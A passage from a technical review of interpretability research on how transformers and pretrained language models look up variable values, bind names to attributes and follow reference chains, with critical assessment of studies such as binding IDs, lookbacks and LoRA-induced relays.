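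This part of the argument is sound for a single head that already attends almost entirely to the wrong token. To explain a delay in the whole model, it must also assume that attention comes to follow syntax early, although it usually starts out fairly even, and that this happens in nearly all heads. A single head that still spread its attention widely could receive a useful signal and learn the lookup.

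Zhao and Du then describe what happens after a head escapes. They split each token's vector into a signal and random context noise, and assume that the noise is unrelated to the errors that drive training. Under this assumption, the updates push the head's query-key matrix towards $\mu_{use}\,\mu_{src}^\top$, where $\mu_{use}$ is the typical vector of a variable in use and $\mu_{src}$ is that of its source. They say that the lookup emerges when the gradient aligns closely enough with this matrix, but they give no numerical threshold for predicting when this will happen.

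A matrix of this form also can't perform the lookup, because it has rank one. Such a head computes one number for each query and one for each key, and multiplies them. Queries whose numbers have the same sign all rank the keys in the same order, so the head can attend most strongly to at most two different targets, however many variables the program has. It could learn to attend from uses to definitions in general, but not to match each name with its own definition. Matching names requires more dimensions, and Wu and colleagues found 26 components for names alone. The account may describe an early step towards the lookup, but it doesn't explain how the model matches names to definitions.

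### Tests in small models

Zhao and Du tested their theory on transformers with three or four layers and short programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`. In one experiment, they tracked the gradients on the embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. The gradients for variables stayed small while the loss was high, then rose sharply as the loss fell. In another, the model first learned to copy a variable's value and then, from step 1,500, to add two variables. In both tasks, attention moved from syntactic tokens to the relevant variables at about the time accuracy rose.

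These observations fit the theory, but most accounts of a sudden improvement would predict them too. The gradient measurements fit the theory rather badly, because the gradients for variables were at first comparable to those for syntactic tokens, whereas gradient starvation implies they should be much smaller.

The interventions are more persuasive. The model learned sooner when the researchers blocked the gradients to the embeddings of syntactic tokens or removed many of those tokens from the programs, and later when they added noise to the gradients for variables. But noise would slow learning under almost any theory, and removing tokens also shortens the input and leaves fewer wrong places to attend to. Blocking the gradients avoids both problems, so it is the best evidence for competition. The size of the effect is uncertain, because all the reported runs used the same random seed and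 plateau length can vary between seeds.

The delay could also have causes unrelated to syntax. Guo and colleagues' three-parameter model has no punctuation, yet its loss also stays flat for a long time before it drops. In Wu and colleagues' programs, the line-1 rule may add to the delay because it already solves many of the examples that would otherwise train the model to follow the chain.

The programs of Wu and colleagues would be a good way to test whether competition from other tokens is the main cause of the delay. Each program has 68 tokens including its answer, and their model trained on all of them, even though only the last depends on following the chain. If the same model trained on the last token alone and still spent thousands of steps on the early-line rules, competition could not be the main cause. Training on intermediate answers, which helped Muşat's models, should shorten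 the plateau under either account, so it can't distinguish them.

### Evidence from pretrained models

The key assumption about curvature has had only a limited test. Zhao and Du shifted the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for code, along directions related to syntax and to variables. Shifts of the same size raised the loss by about 1.4 along the syntax directions and by less than 0.2 along the variable directions. This supports a large difference in curvature in a fully trained model, but the theory requires the difference to exist early in training, before the model has learned the lookup.

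The Pythia checkpoints cover training. In Pythia-160M, the alignment between the gradient and the ideal matrix started near zero, spiked at step 5,000 and rose steadily from step 20,000. The paper defines this alignment using the gradient in one place and the weights in another, so it's unclear which measure rose.

For the attention maps of Pythia-1.4B, the researchers chose the head that attended most to the correct tokens at step 143,000, then looked at the same head at steps 1,000 and 20,000. Choosing the head this way makes a gradual rise more likely to appear, because a different head might have attended to those tokens earlier in training. Zhao and Du attribute the later and weaker development in code to stronger competition from syntax and to the smaller share of code in the training data, but the maps can't separate these two causes.

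Finally, they used the theory to design a training objective for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to fill in a missing variable name in real Python or JavaScript code. They first identified the eight heads in each model that attended most strongly from a variable's use to its definition. Disabling these heads lowered the scores by 3 to 7 percentage points, while disabling eight random heads lowered them by 4 points for Llama on Python and by less than 1 point for the other three model-language pairs.

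The new objective, which they call contrastive, rewards these eight heads for attending more to the definition than to other tokens. The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with several other methods, one of which makes attention sharper without indicating where it should go:

| Training | Llama, Python | Llama, JavaScript | Qwen, Python | Qwen, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
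| None | 0.335 | 0.304 | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.343 | 0.323 | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Sharper attention | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.903 | 0.880 |
| Contrastive objective | 0.362 | 0.344 | 0.909 | 0.884 |

The contrastive objective improved the scores by more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning in all four cases. But sharpening attention alone achieved 59–83% of that gain, so most of the benefit didn't require training the heads on the locations of the definitions. The contrastive method also gave variable names five times the normal weight in the language-modelling loss. The paper describes its baseline as standard fine-tuning, apparently without this extra weight, so some of the advantage may come from the weighting.

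The task also differs from following a reference chain, because the model has to supply a name that fits the context rather than find the value the name stands for. For training, the researchers counted a name's first occurrence as its definition, but that occurrence doesn't give the current value if the program later assigns a new one. The results suggest that training particular attention heads can improve how models handle variables. They do little to explain why models learn the lookup late, because both models could already connect many variables with their definitions before the new training.

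## How pretrained language models match names to values

Large language models learn to look up values as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. They can use dozens of layers to do this, and the names in their prompts are often words with their own meanings. Researchers first looked for the components that fetch a value, and later for the information those components match.

### The components that fetch a variable

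Davies, Nadeau and colleagues studied LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model from Meta, in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023). Their prompts assigned two-digit values to two variables and ended with an expression to complete. For example, given x = 42 and y = 15, the model has to continue x + y with 57. The researchers scored only the first digit of the answer.

They suspected that some components copy x to the final position, where other components do the arithmetic. Patching in activations from a prompt with a different x can't isolate the copying, because it also picks out components that hold the finished sum. The researchers therefore searched for components that meet two conditions:

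- If the patch comes from a prompt in which x is 72, the answer should change from 57 to 87.
- If the patch comes from a prompt with a minus sign in place of the plus, the answer should stay at 57.

A component that carries x meets both conditions because x is 42 regardless of the sign. If the component carries the result instead, it fails when the sign changes, because 42 − 15 is 27.

The model has 1,640 attention heads and MLPs. Davies and colleagues gave each a weight that blended its output at the final position with its output from the other prompt. They trained these weights to satisfy both conditions while patching as few components as possible. The search selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and the MLP in layer 27.

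Patching these ten components changed the first digit as intended in 84% of new prompts. When the patch came from a prompt with the other sign, the model still gave the correct digit 82% of the time, compared with 91% without a patch. The same components worked for multiplication, which the search had not included. Without the condition about the sign, the search instead returned ten MLPs, mostly in late layers. These MLPs probably carry the result.

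The experiment identified which components bring x to the end of the prompt. It couldn't show how the heads distinguish x from y, because the patches never changed the variables' names or order.

### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied what connects a name with its value inside a language model. In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model learned during training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt. Its internal association between the two is called a binding.

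They proposed that the model attaches a common tag, or binding ID, to a name and its attribute. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. The model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. If $k$ is the number of the pair, the vectors for a name $e$ and an attribute $a$ are

$$f_E(e)+b_E(k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_A(a)+b_A(k),$$

where $f$ represents the content and $b$ the tag. The tag can take a different form on names and attributes, as long as the model can match the two forms.

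To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should swap their tags. They did the same for names. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the accuracies (calibrated to reduce the effect of some countries being likelier answers in general) were:

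| Tags swapped | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because a second set of changes should not have repaired the model if the added vectors had simply damaged it. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect.

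Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and binding IDs from one task also worked in others. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. All their interventions held the rest of the stored context fixed, so they show how a model uses binding IDs but not how it creates them.

In another test, the researchers changed the position encoding so that the stored vectors for the two names effectively traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't match names with countries by the positions of their vectors. It could still use tags that depend on order. For example, it could number the pairs as it reads them and store each number in the vectors, so that the number moves with them. The averaging method would tend to preserve such numbers, since the names and countries vary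 from prompt to prompt and only the order stays the same. Later work by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui identified ordering information of this kind inside language models.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses these order numbers, from reading the story to answering the question. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains. If asked what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story says that Bob could see what Carla did.

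They chose three models that scored above 80% both with and without statements about who could see whom:

| Model | No statements about visibility | Explicit statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy is an address, which sits beside some stored content, the payload. The other copy is a pointer at a later position. An attention head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and the match brings the payload forward. For the question about Carla and the cup, Llama-3-70B performs two lookbacks:

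1. In the story, `Carla` receives a number that marks her as the second character, and `cup` receives one that marks it as the second object.
2. The model copies both numbers to `coffee`, where they form an address. `coffee` also has its own number, which marks it as the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their numbers reach the final position and form a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at `coffee` and fetches the number of the drink. This is the binding lookback.
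5. The drink's number then serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same number at `coffee` and fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

The model therefore dereferences twice to answer a question that needs only one hop in the text. A head could in principle have fetched the word during the binding lookback, so this circuit is longer than it needs to be, as are several of those in small trained models.

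The best evidence comes from patching the final position. In a second story, Carla is introduced first and fills the cup with tea, while Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, so the answer is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final position's vector from this run into the original run, one layer at a time. Copying it after layer 56 changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the vector contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer".

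"Beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt. The answer in the second story is the first drink, so the patched vector pointed to the first drink, and later layers looked that up in the original story. A vector that held the word "tea" would have produced "tea", and one that held Carla's name would have led back to "coffee". Nobody patched a pointer in Guo and colleagues' three-layer model, but the same kind of outcome there would reveal a sequential lookup. An earlier version of the study by Prakash and colleagues reports that subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions, a tiny part of the residual stream, were enough to reproduce these two effects.

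Other interventions located the earlier steps. When the researchers swapped the order information stored at the two drinks, the answer switched to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the numbers at the characters and objects had little effect on its own, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. But when the researchers also kept the drinks' vectors fixed, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to "beer". This is good evidence that the pointer and the address are copied from the same source.

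A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" triggers a further lookback. Changing the sentence's vectors affects the answer only up to layer 23, and changing the question's vectors affects it only after layer 31. In the layers between, either change alone leaves the pointer and address mismatched, but changing both together affects the answer throughout these layers. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what this lookback fetches, but they suspect it is the observed character's number.

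### How a lookback differs from an induction head

An induction head's query comes from the current token, which already contains the label, so only the key needs a copy of it. In a lookback, the model copies the information into both the query and the key. The word `Carla` in the question doesn't indicate whether she was the first or second character, so an earlier head has to fetch her position number from the story before a query can include it.

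Prakash and colleagues consider this difference fundamental, but the final matching step is the same. Lookbacks also closely resemble the alternative kind of induction head found in GPT-2, which copies a position into the query. Lookbacks combine that method with the way an ordinary induction head prepares its keys.

The other two models gave similar results on the same stories. Qwen2.5-14B also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, as long as the story didn't mention who could see whom. When it did, none of the models solved the three-character version consistently. On a more varied set of stories called BigToM, Llama-3-70B showed pointers and payloads at similar depths, although the researchers couldn't repeat every experiment. The pointers in BigToM occupied different subspaces, so a vector direction identified in one set of stories may not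 have the same function in another.

All the main experiments used examples that the models had answered correctly, so the results show how the models succeed on these stories, but not why they sometimes fail or why smaller models do much worse.

### Position, name and direct pointer

An order number is easy to use when there are only two drinks. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models then combine three ways of finding the answer. One of their examples pairs people with things they love:

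| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Counterfactual prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The correct answers are "tea" for the original and "pie" for the counterfactual. The researchers took the vector at the final position of the counterfactual prompt, from the last layer before the model fetches the answer, and patched it into the original run. They designed the two prompts so that each mechanism would now produce a different answer:

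| Mechanism | What the patched vector refers to | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2, where Ann is in the counterfactual | jam |
| Lexical | The queried word, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The answer word, pie | pie |
| None of these (the patch has no effect) | – | tea |

The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for "Who loves pie?" than for "What does Pete love?", where a pointer to "pie" seems to require that the model has already found the answer. Because `Pete` comes before `pie`, the causal mask prevents the model from labeling `Pete` with `pie`. The model can instead copy a pointer to `Pete` forward to `pie`. When the question mentions pie, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it to `Pete`.

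"Pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt, so if the model outputs "pie", the patched vector may have contained the word itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original list. Patching at the same layer did not produce "cod", as we would expect if the vector held a pointer to a missing word. Patching one layer later did produce it, so the model could output a word that wasn't in its prompt.

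### How the mix changes

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, relied almost entirely on position when the patched group number was at the start or end of a 20-group list. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the intended one, so the model tracked position only approximately there. Shorter lists showed the same pattern, but position became less reliable in the middle as the lists grew. This explains why position seemed sufficient in earlier studies with two or three groups, where there is hardly any middle.

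The word's place in its group determines which other mechanism helps. For the last word, the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism, since that position can store copies of all the words before it. For the first word, it uses the reflexive mechanism, and for the middle word of a three-word group, it uses both.

The researchers found this pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in ten tasks for two of those models. Varying the wording of the groups didn't change it. These results are the broadest evidence so far on how pretrained models look up values.

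To test whether the three mechanisms account for the models' outputs, the researchers combined them into a simple formula. Let $p$, $l$ and $r$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The score for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal N(i;\,p,\sigma_p^2)\;+\;w_L(l)\,[i=l]\;+\;w_R(r)\,[i=r].$$

The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of exactly one group. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $p$, whose width $\sigma_p$ depends on $p$. A wide curve gives neighbouring groups similar scores. With a width of 1, the central group scores 0.157 more than its neighbour (before multiplying by $w_P$). With a width of 3, the difference is only 0.007, so even a modest lexical or reflexive contribution can decide the answer.

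With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted them to Gemma's average output probabilities for different combinations of $p$, $l$ and $r$, and tested the formula on combinations they had held back. They measured the similarity of the predicted and actual probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they are identical:

| Terms in the formula | First word in group | Middle word | Last word |
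|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares the full formula, which scores about 0.95, with exact position, which scores 0.44. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of position because the measure heavily penalises a prediction that puts all its probability on one group. A bell curve for position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. The other mechanisms still improve the prediction substantially, and the two rows that each omit one of them confirm that their importance depends on the word's place in the group.

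The formula predicts averages over 150 prompts for each combination, so a similarity of 0.95 also doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. These prompts are artificial because they make the mechanisms disagree, whereas in an ordinary prompt all the mechanisms select the same answer. When the researchers made position agree with whichever other mechanism mattered most, the model consistently chose the group that both selected.

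Adding filler sentences between the groups also changed the balance. Small amounts had little effect, but with around 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and position carried almost no usable information in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

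### When the stored values change

In the prompts so far, values stay the same once stated, but in programs and stories they often change. A model could update a stored state after each change or work out the current state when a question requires it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B work out the state when a question requires it.

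Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then list operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The prompt ends with the start of a sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the vector of that last "the". In CodeLlama, probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Probes for which box an object was in, whatever the question, stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. (Both figures cover only objects that the prompt mentions.)

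The last position could lack information about other boxes simply because the question doesn't need it. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the end of the last operation, with no better results. They also looked for updated contents in the phrases that describe each operation and found none. These tests make it less likely that the model keeps a running record of all the boxes, although failed probes can't rule that out.

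Probes recovered the queried box's earlier and final contents best at about the same depth. If the model applied the operations to the box one after another as the last position passed through the layers, the earlier contents should have been easiest to recover in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant operations in parallel once it reaches the question.

The model processes a sentence that puts an object into a box much as it processes the original description. It binds the new object to the box number, and heads at the question later use order information to retrieve the object. Some of the heads that form these bindings differ between the two kinds of sentence, but the subspaces that carry an object's order number are nearly the same. The model therefore adds a binding without changing the earlier ones. Neither putting nor removing an object is quite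 like `x = 7` after `x = 2`, where a new value replaces the old one, so the study doesn't directly test how models handle reassigned variables.

### Removal without a box number

The method for removing objects is less reliable. The model attaches a removal tag to the object in the phrase that removes it, and later layers make that object less likely as an answer. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's token in early layers, CodeLlama listed the removed object again. The box number's token also contained information about which object had been removed from which box, but erasing it there did not have this effect. The tag that suppresses the object therefore seems to mark it as removed without specifying which box it left.

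This shortcut works on the original prompts because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new cases and wrote 300 prompts for each. In the first, the prompt describes removing a hat from one box when the hat is in another. In the second, two boxes each contain a pill, and the prompt describes removing one of the pills. In the third, the prompt describes removing an object and then putting it into a different box.

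| Case | Wrongly omitted, CodeLlama-13B | Wrongly omitted, Llama-3.1-70B | Omissions fixed, CodeLlama-13B | Omissions fixed, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box without it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removed, then put elsewhere | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

Erasing the removal tag in a single layer fixed most of the failures of the first two kinds, which supports the proposed cause. Putting an object back also requires the model to take the order of operations into account, which erasing a tag doesn't help with. Llama's 50% in the last row is based on only about three failures, so it is not informative. But Llama's near-perfect score on these prompts shows that it doesn't simply suppress every object that a prompt has removed.

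### Comparison with the small trained models

The lexical mechanism most closely matches the circuits in small models, because it finds a value by its name, much as an induction head does. To test where the query comes from, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the queried word in Gemma 2 2B from attending to any of the listed words. Accuracy on questions about the last word in a group stayed at 90%, so the queried word itself seems to provide most of the information the query needs.

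Blocking attention from the queried word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence, in layers 8 to 12, reduced accuracy to 6% on questions about the first word in a group. This fits the reflexive mechanism, in which the model must first retrieve a pointer at the queried word's position. Value composition would avoid this extra lookup by copying the value itself to the label's position.

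Order numbers have no clear counterpart in the models trained on assignments. The model that Wu and colleagues trained apparently matched variable names. Running Gur-Arieh and colleagues' counterfactual prompts, rewritten as assignments, on that model would show whether it also uses the order of the lines. Urrutia and colleagues' positional heads lost precision on longer inputs, but this resemblance to order numbers may be superficial, because the heads counted back over a number of tokens, whereas a pretrained model numbers groups of words.

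The models also differ in timing. Wu and colleagues' model passed values from line to line before it reached the question, whereas Tang and colleagues' models combined operations only at the end. The tasks may explain this difference, since a line such as `j = k` takes one value from one earlier line, while a box can gain and lose several objects independently.

Pretrained models don't all fetch values in the same way. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reports a mechanism in Gemma that carried binding information in both queries and keys. The mechanism did not hold in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the keys carried most of this information. The paper advises caution about the comparison because the Llama model may be weak at the task, although an analysis of only its correct answers gave similar results.

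Attention patterns can also mislead in comparisons between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models on naming the city associated with a person. In a Pythia model, removing the heads that seemed to attend to the right city improved performance. These heads mainly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do by default. Excluding such heads solved the problem in Pythia, but in a similar-sized OLMo model it would have excluded the heads that performed the lookup.

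## How far pretrained language models follow reference chains

The pretrained models in the studies above mostly had to find a value that the prompt paired directly with a name. Jin and colleagues measured how long a chain of names can be before such models lose track of it. Their programs look like this:

```
K = apple
M = chair
R = M
B = K
D = B
T = R
print(D)
Output:
```

The next word should be "apple". This program has two chains of three lines each. A chain's length counts all its assignments, including the one with the noun, so a three-line chain takes three hops. The model has to answer without writing out any steps.

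### A limit of two to four lines

Jin and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The largest had 32 billion parameters. Each program had three chains. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the three nouns, a measure they call choice accuracy, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

A model's reach is the longest chain it follows with at least 80% accuracy, interpolated between the tested lengths. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5% on three lines and 54% on four, so linear interpolation gives it a reach of 3.1 lines. The 80% threshold isn't strict, because a model that followed the chain in 70% of programs and guessed in the rest would meet it.

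| Model | Layers | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | 5 lines | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83% | 54% | 41% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 3.6 |

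Across all 13 models, reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Larger models generally reached further than smaller ones in the same family, but OLMo-3-32B got no further than OLMo-3-7B despite having twice as many layers. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash (292 billion parameters) reached 4.0 lines and was close to chance at eight lines.

A lack of layers can't explain these limits, because even at one hop per layer, a model with 36 layers could follow a chain of about 30 lines.

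### How the models answer by default

To find where the models stop following a reference chain, the researchers patched in activations from two kinds of edited program, one with a different noun and one with a redirected pointer.

Qwen3-8B copies the noun from its own line to the question's position only around layer 32 of 36, whether the chain has one line or four. Before that, the model passes information between the program's lines about which root a line ultimately leads to. Jin and colleagues call this information chain identity. They trained linear probes to read it from the pointer in each line, and they count a line as readable if the probe is right at least 75% of the time in programs with two chains.

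When the model correctly answers a question about a five-line chain, the computation goes roughly as follows:

1. The program's lines pass chain identity down the chain. Line 2 points straight to the root line. Line 3 becomes readable at layer 9 and line 4 at layer 17, but line 5 never does.
2. The question's position resolves the remaining pointers, mostly in layers 13 to 22. It goes from line 5 to line 4, which already carries the chain identity.
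3. Around layer 32, the question's position copies the noun from the root line.

By contrast, the model that Wu and colleagues trained moved the value itself from line to line. Qwen's method is closer to a lookback, since it fetches the word well after determining where to read.

These steps can cover five lines, yet Qwen's reach is only 3.1. Part of the reason is that a probe which can read the chain at a given line doesn't necessarily do so reliably. With two chains, a probe that identified the chain half the time and guessed otherwise would also be right 75% of the time. The patching results also come only from programs the model answered correctly.

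The researchers tested this account by preventing the question's position from attending to lines with pointers. Blocking this attention in the layers where that position normally resolves pointers reduced accuracy on two-line chains from 99% to 76% in Qwen3-8B and from 93% to 40% in OLMo-3-7B. Blocking it after those layers but before the model copies the noun changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

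The researchers also measured how many layers it takes for a pointer's effect to leave its own line. The average was 7.1 layers, and it hardly changed between models with 16 and 64 layers. This would explain why additional depth helps so little, because the extra layers mostly fall outside the stretch in which the model follows pointers. The count for any single model depends on how the tracing was set up, so the average is more reliable than the individual figures.

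### A small change at one layer

Jin and colleagues then froze all of Qwen3-8B's weights and trained a small addition at the input to layer 14. It is a form of LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common way to adjust a model through a few extra parameters. For a residual-stream vector $h$, it computes

$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BA\,h .$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the vector's 4,096 dimensions to eight numbers, $B$ expands them back to 4,096, and $s$ is a single number that stays very close to 1. Together they have $2\times 8\times 4{,}096+1=65{,}537$ parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. The same calculation runs separately at each position, so only the frozen attention heads can move information from one line to another.

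The training data were 19,200 programs, each with two chains of up to 20 lines. A penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text kept its perplexity on that text (a measure of prediction error) almost constant, at 10.15 compared with 10.14 before training. On chains of 24 lines, longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. Two further training runs scored about 95%. With a LoRA trained on chains of up to 40 lines, the model could follow chains of up to 50.

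The increase from 15.5% to 99% overstates how much better the model became at following chains. These scores measure exact accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the right noun is the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary. Picking one of the two nouns at random would score 50%, so the original model often failed to produce either of them. When the researchers trained the same kind of LoRA at layer 26, the model learned to output one of the nouns but hardly learned which, and it scored 54.5%. The remaining increase, from 54.5% to 99%, is a better estimate of the improvement in following chains.

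The new ability also depended on the kind of program. In the training programs, the first lines of both chains came before the second lines, and so on. When the chains were randomly interleaved instead, accuracy on 24-line programs was 76.5%. Adding a third chain reduced accuracy on 16-line programs from 98.5% to 58%, although the unchanged model scored only 8%. A separate LoRA trained on three chains of Python-like assignments also worked on JavaScript assignments and on English sentences such as "B means the same as A".

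### The relay in the middle layers

With the LoRA, program lines pass chain identity much further than before. Jin and colleagues call this the relay. In 16-line programs, it was still at line 3 after layer 15, and then advanced as follows:

| After layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last readable line | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Lines gained in this layer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
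| How many lines up the chain heads attend | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In any one layer, the relay never advanced more lines than the heads attended up. This makes sense if a line gets the information about its chain by attending to a line that already carries it. A line four places below the last readable line can then become readable in the next layer only if a head there attends at least four lines up. The result moves to the question's position a few layers later, from about layer 23.

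To attend that far, a line needs the names of variables further up its chain. Suppose the program contains `w = j`, `j = k` and `k = m`. The line `w = j` names only its parent, the line that defines `j`. By attending to the parent, it can get the name `k`, which a later layer can use to attend directly to `k = m`. After the researchers added the LoRA, probes could recover names from three to seven lines up, with closer names appearing in earlier layers. The probes' accuracy was only 14–41%, but guessing would give 3%.

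Experiments with the looped model Ouro-1.4B support this account. Blocking attention to parent lines in the second loop lowered the probes' accuracy for names four lines up from 29% to 18%, close to the 13% measured after the first loop. Most of the names that the probes gained in the second loop therefore probably came from parent lines.

The relay resembles pointer doubling because later layers took longer jumps and many lines advanced at once, but the jumps grew by only one or two lines at a time instead of doubling. The heads also spread their attention over several earlier lines. One head in Ouro put 8% to 20% of its attention on each of the six lines above.

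The best evidence that the relay produces the answers comes from blocking attention. When the researchers prevented each pointer from attending to its parent line in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 99% when they instead blocked attention to the equivalent lines of the other chain. It stayed at 98% or more when they blocked attention to parent lines only in layers 23 to 29, after the relay had finished. The relay therefore depends on the links within the chain, and only while it is advancing.

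With two chains, a model can also tell that a line belongs to one chain by ruling out the other. The researchers found signs of this in Ouro and repeated the experiment with three chains. After three loops, blocking each line's attention to lines beyond its parent in its own chain reduced reach from 12.7 to 7.6 lines, while blocking attention to the other chains had little effect.

### Why the change has to come early

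Moving the LoRA from layer 20 to layer 21 of Qwen3-8B reduced its reach from 20.5 to 5.2 lines. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar limits, between layers 12 and 15. A LoRA placed past the limit can't start a relay, but a relay that has already started can continue past it.

Jin and colleagues tried to predict this limit from the unchanged model, using the average layer by which half of a pointer's effect has left its own line. They registered the prediction in advance, and it met their criterion for accuracy in three of four new models. Across all nine models, simply placing the limit 48% of the way through the network did about as well, but they chose that percentage after seeing the results.

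Looped models offer a different test. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and trained with four loops. Without the LoRA, additional loops barely help: its reach on three-chain programs was 1.6 lines after two loops and 2.2 after five. With a LoRA at layer 6 and two chains, its reach after each loop was:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on up to 20 lines | 1.9 | 7.1 | 17 | 27 | 37 | 41 |
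| LoRA trained on up to 40 lines | – | 7.4 | 25 | 60 | 146 | at least 160 |

After eight loops, Ouro with the second LoRA still answered 87% of questions about 160-line chains correctly, but after twelve loops its reach fell to 20 lines.

A LoRA at layer 20 of Ouro comes after the layers that carry the relay, but those layers run again in the next loop. The model followed chains for at least 24 lines when this LoRA was applied in all four loops. When it was applied only in the last loop, the model followed them for 2.6 lines, compared with 21.6 for a last-loop LoRA at layer 6. Repeating layers also helped Qwen3-8B. Sending the vectors through its layers 14 to 22 two more times, with a LoRA trained for this purpose, raised accuracy on 64-line chains from 34% to 92%.

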